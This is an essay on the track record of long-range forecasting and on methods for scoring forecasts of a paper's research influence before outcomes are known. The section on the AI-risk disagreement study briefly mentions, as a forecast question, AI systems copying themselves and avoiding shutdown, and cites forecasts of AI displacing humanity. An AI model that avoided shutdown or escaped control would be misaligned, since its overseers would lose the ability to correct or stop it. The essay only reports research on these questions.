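Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, argues that hit rates below 50% can be respectable if the predictions were hard, even though they may look no better than tossing a coin. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test the common view that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. He asked a research firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

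The choice of writers was a good one, because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb used only their non-fiction, searching about a third of it for predictions, and rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). These are the results for horizons of at least 30 years, leaving out ambiguous cases:

| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult predictions correct (rated 4 or 5) |
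|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad.

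Karnofsky is right that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, because a detailed prediction about life in 50 years can be wrong in countless ways and random guesses would rarely be right. In research, a forecaster whose picks succeeded 45% of the time would have a lift of 9 if the base rate were 5%. He also distinguishes overconfidence from a poor choice of possibilities, two faults that critics often combine. Forecasters such as Kahn and Wiener can be far too confident and still produce a useful list of possibilities.

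The difficulty ratings are the weakest part of the evidence. The scorers assigned them long after the events, and a detailed prediction that came true can easily look more prescient than one that failed. That could explain why Asimov and Clarke appear to have done slightly better on difficult predictions than overall. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark and that other readers could reach a different verdict.

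The blogger Dan Luu reached a different verdict on a different group. Working from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, Luu found accuracy rates of 3% for Michio Kaku, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Such rates depend heavily on the scorer. An article that credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy cited the same list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%. Karnofsky describes two other assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In these assessments, his predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, while his wrong predictions for 2019 outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one.

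Luu found that people with deep knowledge of a subject did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. But Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, knowing they had decent records, so the comparison can't show that deep knowledge caused their success. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, was right every time, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bold ones.

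### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking for probabilities on precise questions chosen in advance. In his best-known study, which covered political forecasts of mostly one to five years, specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. He also asked a few questions about longer periods as a side project, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later scored those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

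Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes.

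The table gives their Brier scores beside those of two simple rules. One rule always predicted no change. The other assigned every candidate a probability of change equal to the actual frequency over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecaster or rule | Proliferation, 5 years | Proliferation, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
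| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists clearly beat both the rules and the generalists in forecasting proliferation at 25 years. The specialists' AUC hardly declined with time, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

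Poast suggests that outsiders overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon, and that forecasting border disputes takes less technical knowledge. When non-specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists. Another commentator, Daniel Treisman, argues that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. The causes of border changes may vary too much from case to case to be learned this way.

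These results are among the best for any long-range forecasts, but the subjects were unusually favourable. Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. Over all three horizons, only about 8% of the proliferation questions resolved yes, so someone who always answered no would have been right about 92% of the time. Specialists were on the correct side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts, and the other forecasters in 94%.

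A high AUC was also easier to reach than it sounds. For India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Iraq, the average 25-year forecast was at least 37% among both specialists and generalists, and for most other candidates it was far lower. Suppose someone had simply divided the candidates into these five suspects and everyone else. Across the two years there were five successes, all among the suspects, and 37 failures, of which four were suspects (Iran and Iraq, each counted twice). The rule would have ranked 165 of the 185 pairs correctly and tied the other 20, giving

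AUC = (165 + ½ × 20) ÷ 185 = 0.95

This score is higher than the generalists' 0.89 and close to the specialists' 0.97. The rule benefits from pooled opinion, but it shows that much of the score comes from knowing which countries were more likely to build a bomb, for example that Pakistan was more likely to than Sweden.

The five successes represent only three events, because North Korea and Pakistan each count twice, once for the 1988 forecast and once for the 1997 forecast. Two of those events, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, were closely linked. Four of the five successes came within ten years of the forecast. The 25-year result therefore rests on one later success, North Korea's 2006 test counted from 1988, and on the many countries that remained without nuclear weapons.

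Within research, drug development may be the closest parallel to nuclear proliferation, because a treatment has to pass known stages and specialists can see which technical obstacles remain. The influence of a new paper seems more like a border change, since it depends on what many other people decide to do, sometimes in fields its authors never considered. Specialists' success in forecasting proliferation is therefore only weak evidence that they could pick the papers that will be influential in 25 years.

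### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, compared forecasts from 169 people about threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had already proved unusually accurate on short-range questions. For some questions that would take too long to settle, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

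By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities. Forecasts of such quantities can look accurate even when they use no knowledge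 of the subject.

The forecasters' largest errors were on questions about change, and the two groups erred in different places. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that occurred, three on standard tests and one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
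| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and there the experts were further off. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may have expected too much of new technology and superforecasters too little, and these errors may have partly cancelled out in the overall scores. With only 38 questions, a different mix of subjects could have put either group ahead.

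The AI results also qualify the earlier finding that computing is easy to forecast. AI was already progressing rapidly in 2022, yet most of these forecasters expected less progress than occurred. A visible trend helps forecasters only if they expect it to continue and judge its speed correctly.

For research influence, the closest equivalents of the two rules are ranking papers by their current citations and by how quickly they are gaining new ones. The tournament gives no reason to assume that a panel of experts would beat either. It does suggest that funders who already use several referees could improve their forecasts at little cost by asking each referee for a probability and taking the median. However, the tournament's forecasts covered only about three years, and few resembled a judgment about a particular finding.

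### Whether short-range skill predicts long-range skill

If people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over 20, a funder could choose advisers by their short-term records instead of waiting decades. Tetlock and colleagues provide some support for this, since their proliferation specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters at both five and 25 years.

The two results are not independent. A 25-year forecast includes the first five years, so Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test counts in favour of the same 1997 forecasters at every horizon. Forecasts of the h-index have the same flaw. It would be cleaner to score the later period separately, but North Korea's nuclear test was the only new success between the fifth and the 25th year after 1997.

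Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the decline in accuracy and extended them. The curves imply that proliferation specialists forecasting 100 years ahead would still beat a forecaster who always says 50%. That is a very low standard for rare events. In the 25-year proliferation data, always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.12 for always saying "no change".

In the 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war, specialists put the risk within ten years at 5% on average and the others put it at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had been more accurate so far would not have changed anyone's estimate of the longer risk.

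The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a similar result with more people. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how large they thought various risks were by 2100, so the more accurate forecasters didn't share a distinctive view that others could adopt. Nobody yet knows whose long-range forecasts are right, so this doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless over longer periods. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which would weaken any correlation that does exist.

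Evidence from a funder's own forecasts is more encouraging, but only over shorter periods. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about its grants and reported that longer horizons did not reduce accuracy. But in 2019 Muehlhauser was still waiting for many of these forecasts to come due, so the 2022 check provides little evidence about horizons of ten years or more. He also noted that staff wrote many of them too quickly and imprecisely to be scored. If the scorable ones were about simpler matters, such as whether a grantee would hire someone by a certain date, their accuracy may not show that staff can judge the importance of research.

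None of these studies followed the same people from short-range forecasts about research to long-range ones. Someone who is good at predicting a paper's citations next year may just know which topics are fashionable, and that knowledge could be useless after 20 years. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. Researchers can then check whether the people who were most accurate by 2025 stayed ahead, but the questions are about world risks rather than the influence of research.

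## Ways to assess a forecast before its outcome is known

Suppose a specialist reads a new paper in December 2026 and predicts that it will shape its field within ten years. To make the prediction scorable, the specialist gives the paper a 20% chance, four times the base rate, of ranking in the top 5% of papers from the same field and year by citations at the end of 2036. A funder who has to decide this year whether to trust the specialist can't wait for the 2036 result.

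The funder could judge a forecast by something available sooner, such as early citations, the answer to a near-term question or the opinions of other specialists. It could also promise now that a panel will judge the paper later. Each of these can reward a bad forecast if the substitute differs from the real outcome.

### Early measurements that stand in for late ones

The simplest substitute for an outcome that isn't yet known is an early measurement multiplied by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies estimate long-run effects, calls this an "autosurrogate". For example, if older papers had six times as many citations after ten years as after two, a new paper with ten citations after two years is forecast to have 60 after ten.

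Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They designed the method for experiments on policies such as job training, whose effects take years to appear:

1. Take an older group of people whose early measurements and late outcomes are both known, and fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements.
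2. Collect the same early measurements in a new experiment, from people who received the treatment and people who did not.
3. Apply the formula to both groups. The difference between their average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

The World Bank blog Development Impact writes out the first step for job training:

employment after nine years = a + b₁ × employment in quarter 1 + … + b₆ × employment in quarter 6 + error

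A version for papers, with invented weights, might be

ten-year citations = 5 + 4 × citations in year one + 6 × citations in year two

A paper with two citations in its first year and eight in its second would get a forecast of 61.

Such a forecast depends on comparability, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) defines as having the same relationship between early and late measurements in the new data as in the old. Estimating a treatment's effect also requires surrogacy, meaning that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Suppose a publicity campaign brings a paper one extra citation in its second year. The formula would predict six extra citations after ten years, but the true gain may be only one if the campaign attracted brief interest.

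Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results from four sites. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them using records from the other three sites. Using six quarters of early data, they came close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of an estimate based on all nine years of results. The index can give a more precise estimate than the long-term outcome does because it leaves out late changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

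The test conditions were favourable because all four sites belonged to one experiment in one state. Athey and colleagues also learned that six quarters were enough by comparing the estimates with the known answer. They recommend building a "library" of which early measurements have worked across many studies, so that researchers can choose which measurements to use before seeing any late results.

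Companies have tested the surrogate index over shorter periods. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue once the first month had passed. A policy based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo, so how the researchers combined the early data mattered. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix and concluded that running more and shorter ones was probably worth some loss of reliability. Both companies could compare new customers with very recent ones, which a forecaster of ten-year citations can't do with papers.

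By the end of 2028 the December 2026 paper will have two years of citations, but the newest papers with ten-year totals will date from 2018, and citation habits can change a lot in eight years. If better search tools led authors to cite new work sooner but not more often overall, the paper might receive 4 and 16 early citations instead of 2 and 8. Its forecast would then rise from 61 to 117, although its ten-year total would still be 61. A forecaster can look for past shifts by fitting the formula to papers from 2000 and testing it on papers from 2010, but this test can't detect a shift that began in 2025.

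Hidden causes that affect both early and later outcomes are another source of error. A famous laboratory attracts both early and late citations, so older records exaggerate how much an extra early citation would add later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such causes lead to overestimated effects and can reverse their sign. For example, a subscription service might greatly increase use among customers who would have stayed anyway but slightly reduce it among those close to leaving, so total use would rise while the number of subscribers fell. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with hidden causes.

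If the specialist claims only to predict citations, surrogacy and hidden causes matter less, because the specialist has to predict the total but doesn't have to explain it. The index would still miss sleeping beauties, which are papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited.

### Near-term questions that would change a long-term belief

Early measurements need not be numbers that every paper has. A forecaster can also pick a question about one paper whose answer will arrive soon and would change the long-term forecast. Let p be the present probability of success and q the chance that the answer is yes. After a yes the probability becomes p₁, and after a no it becomes p₀. A consistent forecaster's numbers satisfy

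p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

The share of the expected Brier score that the answer should remove is

[q × (p₁ − p)² + (1 − q) × (p₀ − p)²] ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

For the December 2026 paper, p is 20%. A good question might be whether three unconnected research groups will have published work using its method by the end of 2028. If the specialist gives this a 30% chance and would raise the forecast to 50% after a yes, a no must lower it to about 7%. The answer should remove 24% of the uncertainty. Whether a newspaper covers the paper would be a poor question. If coverage also has a 30% chance but would raise the forecast only to 24%, the answer should remove less than 1% of the uncertainty.

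The largest test of this approach took on a much harder subject, whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed on this question. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts, and the 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs.

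The median concerned participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer should narrow the gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

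Some questions mattered more to individuals. The institute gives the example of someone whose forecast of 25% would fall to 6.2% after one answer, which has a 20% chance, and rise to 29.7% after the other. Even that question would remove only about 5% of the person's uncertainty by the formula above.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why their views moved so little. Much of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. No event before 2030 could settle a disagreement about the centuries after it. Rosenberg and colleagues also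 point out that if one question could resolve a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

The method assumes that people know how an answer would change their minds and will change them when it arrives. Nobody can check this for the 22 participants before 2030. For research papers, a forecaster can partly check it now by counting how often older papers whose methods spread to three outside groups within two years went on to reach the top 5%, and comparing that share with the specialist's 50%.

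Choosing the questions also takes judgment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose measuring how well forecasters predict one another's judgments of which questions are informative. That would identify questions a group finds persuasive, though the group could be wrong about whether they are informative.

A near-term question can also give people a reason to answer a long-term one honestly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms, including choice-matching, which groups people by their answer to the long-term question and pays them partly for their group's accuracy on the near-term one. Someone who doubts that fusion will supply much energy by 2100 should expect other doubters to make the best forecasts about fusion over the next few years, and so has a reason to join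 their group by answering honestly.

This method works only if people believe the two answers are positively correlated. When researchers in Warsaw linked willingness to pay for solar panels with spending on reforestation, only 54% of survey respondents believed the two rose together, and up to 25% believed the opposite.

### Reciprocal scoring

Both groups in the AI study considered it highly informative whether their own peers changed their minds. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts more directly. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. For the December 2026 paper, two teams of specialists could estimate its chance of reaching the top 5%, and the funder could score their estimates the same day.

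The method works if forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural meeting point for people who can't communicate. But forecasters could also meet at the answer that takes the least work. If everyone gives each paper the base rate of 5%, both teams get perfect scores without reading anything. Karger and colleagues show that this outcome is not stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and if those who work hard expect to reach the same answer.

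In a test of the incentive, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, less than four weeks ahead. One group did not expect to be scored. A second competed for prizes based on their Brier scores against the actual outcomes. The third competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters.

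| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

The errors are group medians, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did as well as outcome scoring on the main measure and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). Both scored groups did better than the people who expected no scoring.

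This is good evidence that the prospect of a reciprocal score makes people try harder, but the test was easier than what a funder would face. Lehmann notes that participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel they had reason to think was more accurate than they were. Two teams of equals would have less reason to treat each other's median as a guide to the truth, and experienced forecasters might be better at coordinating. The questions also covered only weeks, so the experiment can't show that anyone can forecast ten years ahead.

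### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring discourages a specialist from reporting an unusual opinion. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, pays extra for answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The information score for an answer is

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

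where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose the funder asks 100 specialists whether the paper will reach the top 5%. If 30% say yes when everyone predicted 20%, each yes earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Each no earns ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Specialists who are impressed by the paper will usually give a higher estimate of how many colleagues are impressed than specialists who aren't. Each specialist therefore expects others to underestimate how common his or her honest answer is. The mathematics requires everyone to start from the same beliefs and differ only in the private evidence they have seen. The original version also needs a large group, and few narrow research fields have 100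 specialists willing to assess the same paper.

A positive score does not mean that an answer is right. In the example, yes scores higher than no whether the paper succeeds or fails, even though yes voters are a minority. In an energy-price study that Lehmann criticises, experts would have scored well for predicting a rise in Australian oil prices of 11% to 25%, or of more than 51%, but badly for predicting a rise between the two, an ordering that no actual price could justify.

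Lehmann found little direct evidence that the scoring itself works. Most experiments didn't explain the scoring rule and only told people that honest answers would earn more. That message does have an effect. In one study, people giving away real earnings donated 44% of them, while people answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%. The figure was 47% among those told that the scoring rewarded honesty. But people know a good deal about their own generosity, while an honest specialist may know nothing about which papers will matter in ten years.

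### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs to learn the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed chance. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and most of the earlier forecasters are paid for moving the probability towards it:

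payment = r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)]

Here p is the previous forecast, q is the forecaster's own and r is the market's final forecast. Suppose a specialist raises the paper's probability from 20% to 30%. If the market closes at 40%, the specialist earns about 0.08 units. If it closes at 20%, the specialist loses about 0.03 units.

The last forecaster has seen the most information, so the closing forecast should be the best available. But someone near the end could push it in a profitable direction, because the last forecaster will read and respond to their forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the final few forecasters a flat fee. If a market averages 25 forecasts and pays the last five a flat fee, it has a 4% chance of closing after each forecast, and any one forecaster has about an 18% chance of receiving the fee.

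If everyone repeats the first forecast, p and q are equal and nobody earns anything, so this method doesn't reward lazy agreement, which reciprocal scoring has to guard against. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium: nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters start with the same beliefs and that each adds evidence whose errors are independent of the others'. Specialists who read the same reviews and heard the same conference talks would violate the second assumption.

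Srinivasan and colleagues say their design still needs empirical tests, though Lehmann describes two experiments with earlier versions of the idea. In one, people watched balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share of black balls. A self-resolving market was as accurate as one that paid out based on the real share, but so many people failed a comprehension check that participants may not have known which kind of market they were in. In the other experiment, which had only 78 participants, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

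The organisers of one real market paid traders according to its final prices, although they had not planned to. The market was on Many Labs 2, a large project to replicate psychology studies, and the replications were taking much longer than expected. None of the traders objected, and the prices later proved right for 75% of the findings. Lehmann points out that this is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected to be paid on the real results.

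### Rewarding a shared mistake

All three ways of scoring people against one another can reward an error that everyone makes. Suppose specialists give the December 2026 paper a 30% chance because its topic is fashionable, when a fair estimate is 5%. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who reports 5% misses the other team's median by 25 percentage points, while one who also believes 5% but reports 30% gets a perfect score.

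Karger and colleagues' second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be inaccurate. In August 2020 they asked two teams of experienced forecasters to predict US deaths from COVID-19, both overall and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was almost 379,000. They predicted about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

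The forecasters had allowed for some of this, since they gave a 25% chance that the count would exceed a level close to the one reached in 2020. But a policymaker who took the teams' agreement to confirm the central forecast would have been badly misled. The policy rankings are harder to judge, because nobody can observe what the other policies would have done. Later research was consistent with the low rank for banning gatherings of more than 50 people but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams ranked as the best single policy.

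In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants said the beliefs they reported had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, though by only about 15% on average.

Karger and colleagues expect large teams to reduce the problem of ignored evidence. If each of the other team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the article can therefore assume the other team knows about it too. This calculation treats the searches as independent, but all 50 members will miss an article written in a language that none of them reads.

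The Forecasting Research Institute is collecting evidence on whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of global catastrophe. They may have had better judgment or may just have been closer to the majority view. Questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050 may show which explanation is right.

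One option is to check only a few forecasts against outcomes. Lehmann explains that under a standard accuracy score, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, even if there is only a small chance that the score will be used. A funder could collect forecasts on 200 papers, announce that experts will examine ten of them in detail, and choose the ten at random after the forecasts are in. Forecasters would then have a reason to be accurate about all 200. This saves work when checking is expensive, but the funder would still have to wait for the outcomes.

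### Waiting for a later panel

A funder can arrange now for a panel to judge a paper's long-term influence, instead of substituting an earlier measure. In 2036, for example, the panel could decide whether the paper had shaped its field, much as test-of-time award committees do, and could consider influence that citation counts miss. Until then, forecasters could trade contracts on the panel's verdict.

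A ten-year wait greatly weakens the incentive to trade. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2036 if the panel says yes, and a trader thinks the chance is 20%. If the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth 0.20 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 12 cents, today. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the panel says no, is worth about 49 cents. The trader has no reason to buy either contract when the market price of a yes is between 12 and 51 cents. If the panel met in one year, the range would be only 19 to 24 cents.

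Paying interest on traders' deposits would narrow the gap, but traders would still face the risk that the market closes or that they need the money sooner. They could sell their contracts early, but their profit would then depend on what the next buyer believed, so for a while the market would work much like a self-resolving one.

Panels also make mistakes, which matter most when success is rare. Suppose a panel recognises 80% of the papers that shaped their field and wrongly credits 10% of those that didn't. If 5% of papers shaped their field, the panel would endorse 13.5% of all papers, and about 70% of its endorsements would be wrong. Such error rates are plausible, given how often two NeurIPS committees disagreed about the same papers. A forecaster trying to earn money would try to predict the panel's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

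Asking a panel sooner shortens the wait, but its verdict is then another forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the organiser of a self-resolving market could make trusted people its last forecasters. Five respected specialists could close the market on the December 2026 paper within a month. Traders would have a strong incentive to predict what the specialists think, which is useful only if the specialists are good judges.

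Rogers (2022), in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, proposes that scientists, rather than a central panel, write the questions, make the predictions and judge the results through a public database. Rogers describes a prototype called Ex Quaerum. The system would spread the work and leave a searchable record. But the same community would make and judge the forecasts, so the system would need safeguards against scientists judging their own field's predictions too favorably.

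### Paying for success afterwards

In retrospective funding, a funder promises to reward research once it has proved valuable, and investors can support promising projects now in return for a share of any reward. Investors who recognise important work early should make money, and researchers get some of the funds before anyone knows the result.

The long wait reduces how much money reaches the paper's authors. If the funder offers $1 million in 2036 and an investor gives them a 20% chance of winning it, the expected reward is $200,000. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay at most about $77,000 for that chance today, and less if they doubted that the funder would still exist and keep its promise.

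The scheme also pays investors for successes, but they can lose only their original stake however much damage a project does, so risky projects may look more attractive to investors than they are to society. Investors would have a reason to publicise the papers they had backed, which could help cause the success they were betting on. A reward for influence alone would be just as large if rivals would soon have done the same work.

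### Combining early and late scores

A funder can change how it scores forecasts over the ten years as outcomes become known. Lehmann describes a method for this called Full Accuracy Scoring, which Atanasov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It scores forecasts on real outcomes where these exist, and gives the rest a provisional score by comparing them with the combined opinion of other forecasters. A score based on the real outcome replaces the provisional one when that outcome is known.

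Atanasov and colleagues tried this on two past forecasting tournaments. At every stage, the combined scores were better than the scores from settled questions alone at predicting who would finish as the most accurate forecasters. The advantage was largest when few questions had outcomes and shrank as more were settled. However, the provisional scores predicted real accuracy very well in one tournament and barely at all in the other, and Lehmann found no explanation for the difference.

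Other specialists could provide the provisional score for the specialist's claim in December 2026. By the end of 2028, the funder could add the use of the method by outside groups and a forecast from the paper's first two years of citations. If the funder asked the same specialist such questions about 100 new papers, it would have 100 real outcomes to score by 2028. It could then measure how well the specialist predicts the early spread of research, but it would still have to assume that this skill extends to 2036. If the funder also asked for ten-year forecasts in 2026, someone could test that assumption when the final counts arrive.
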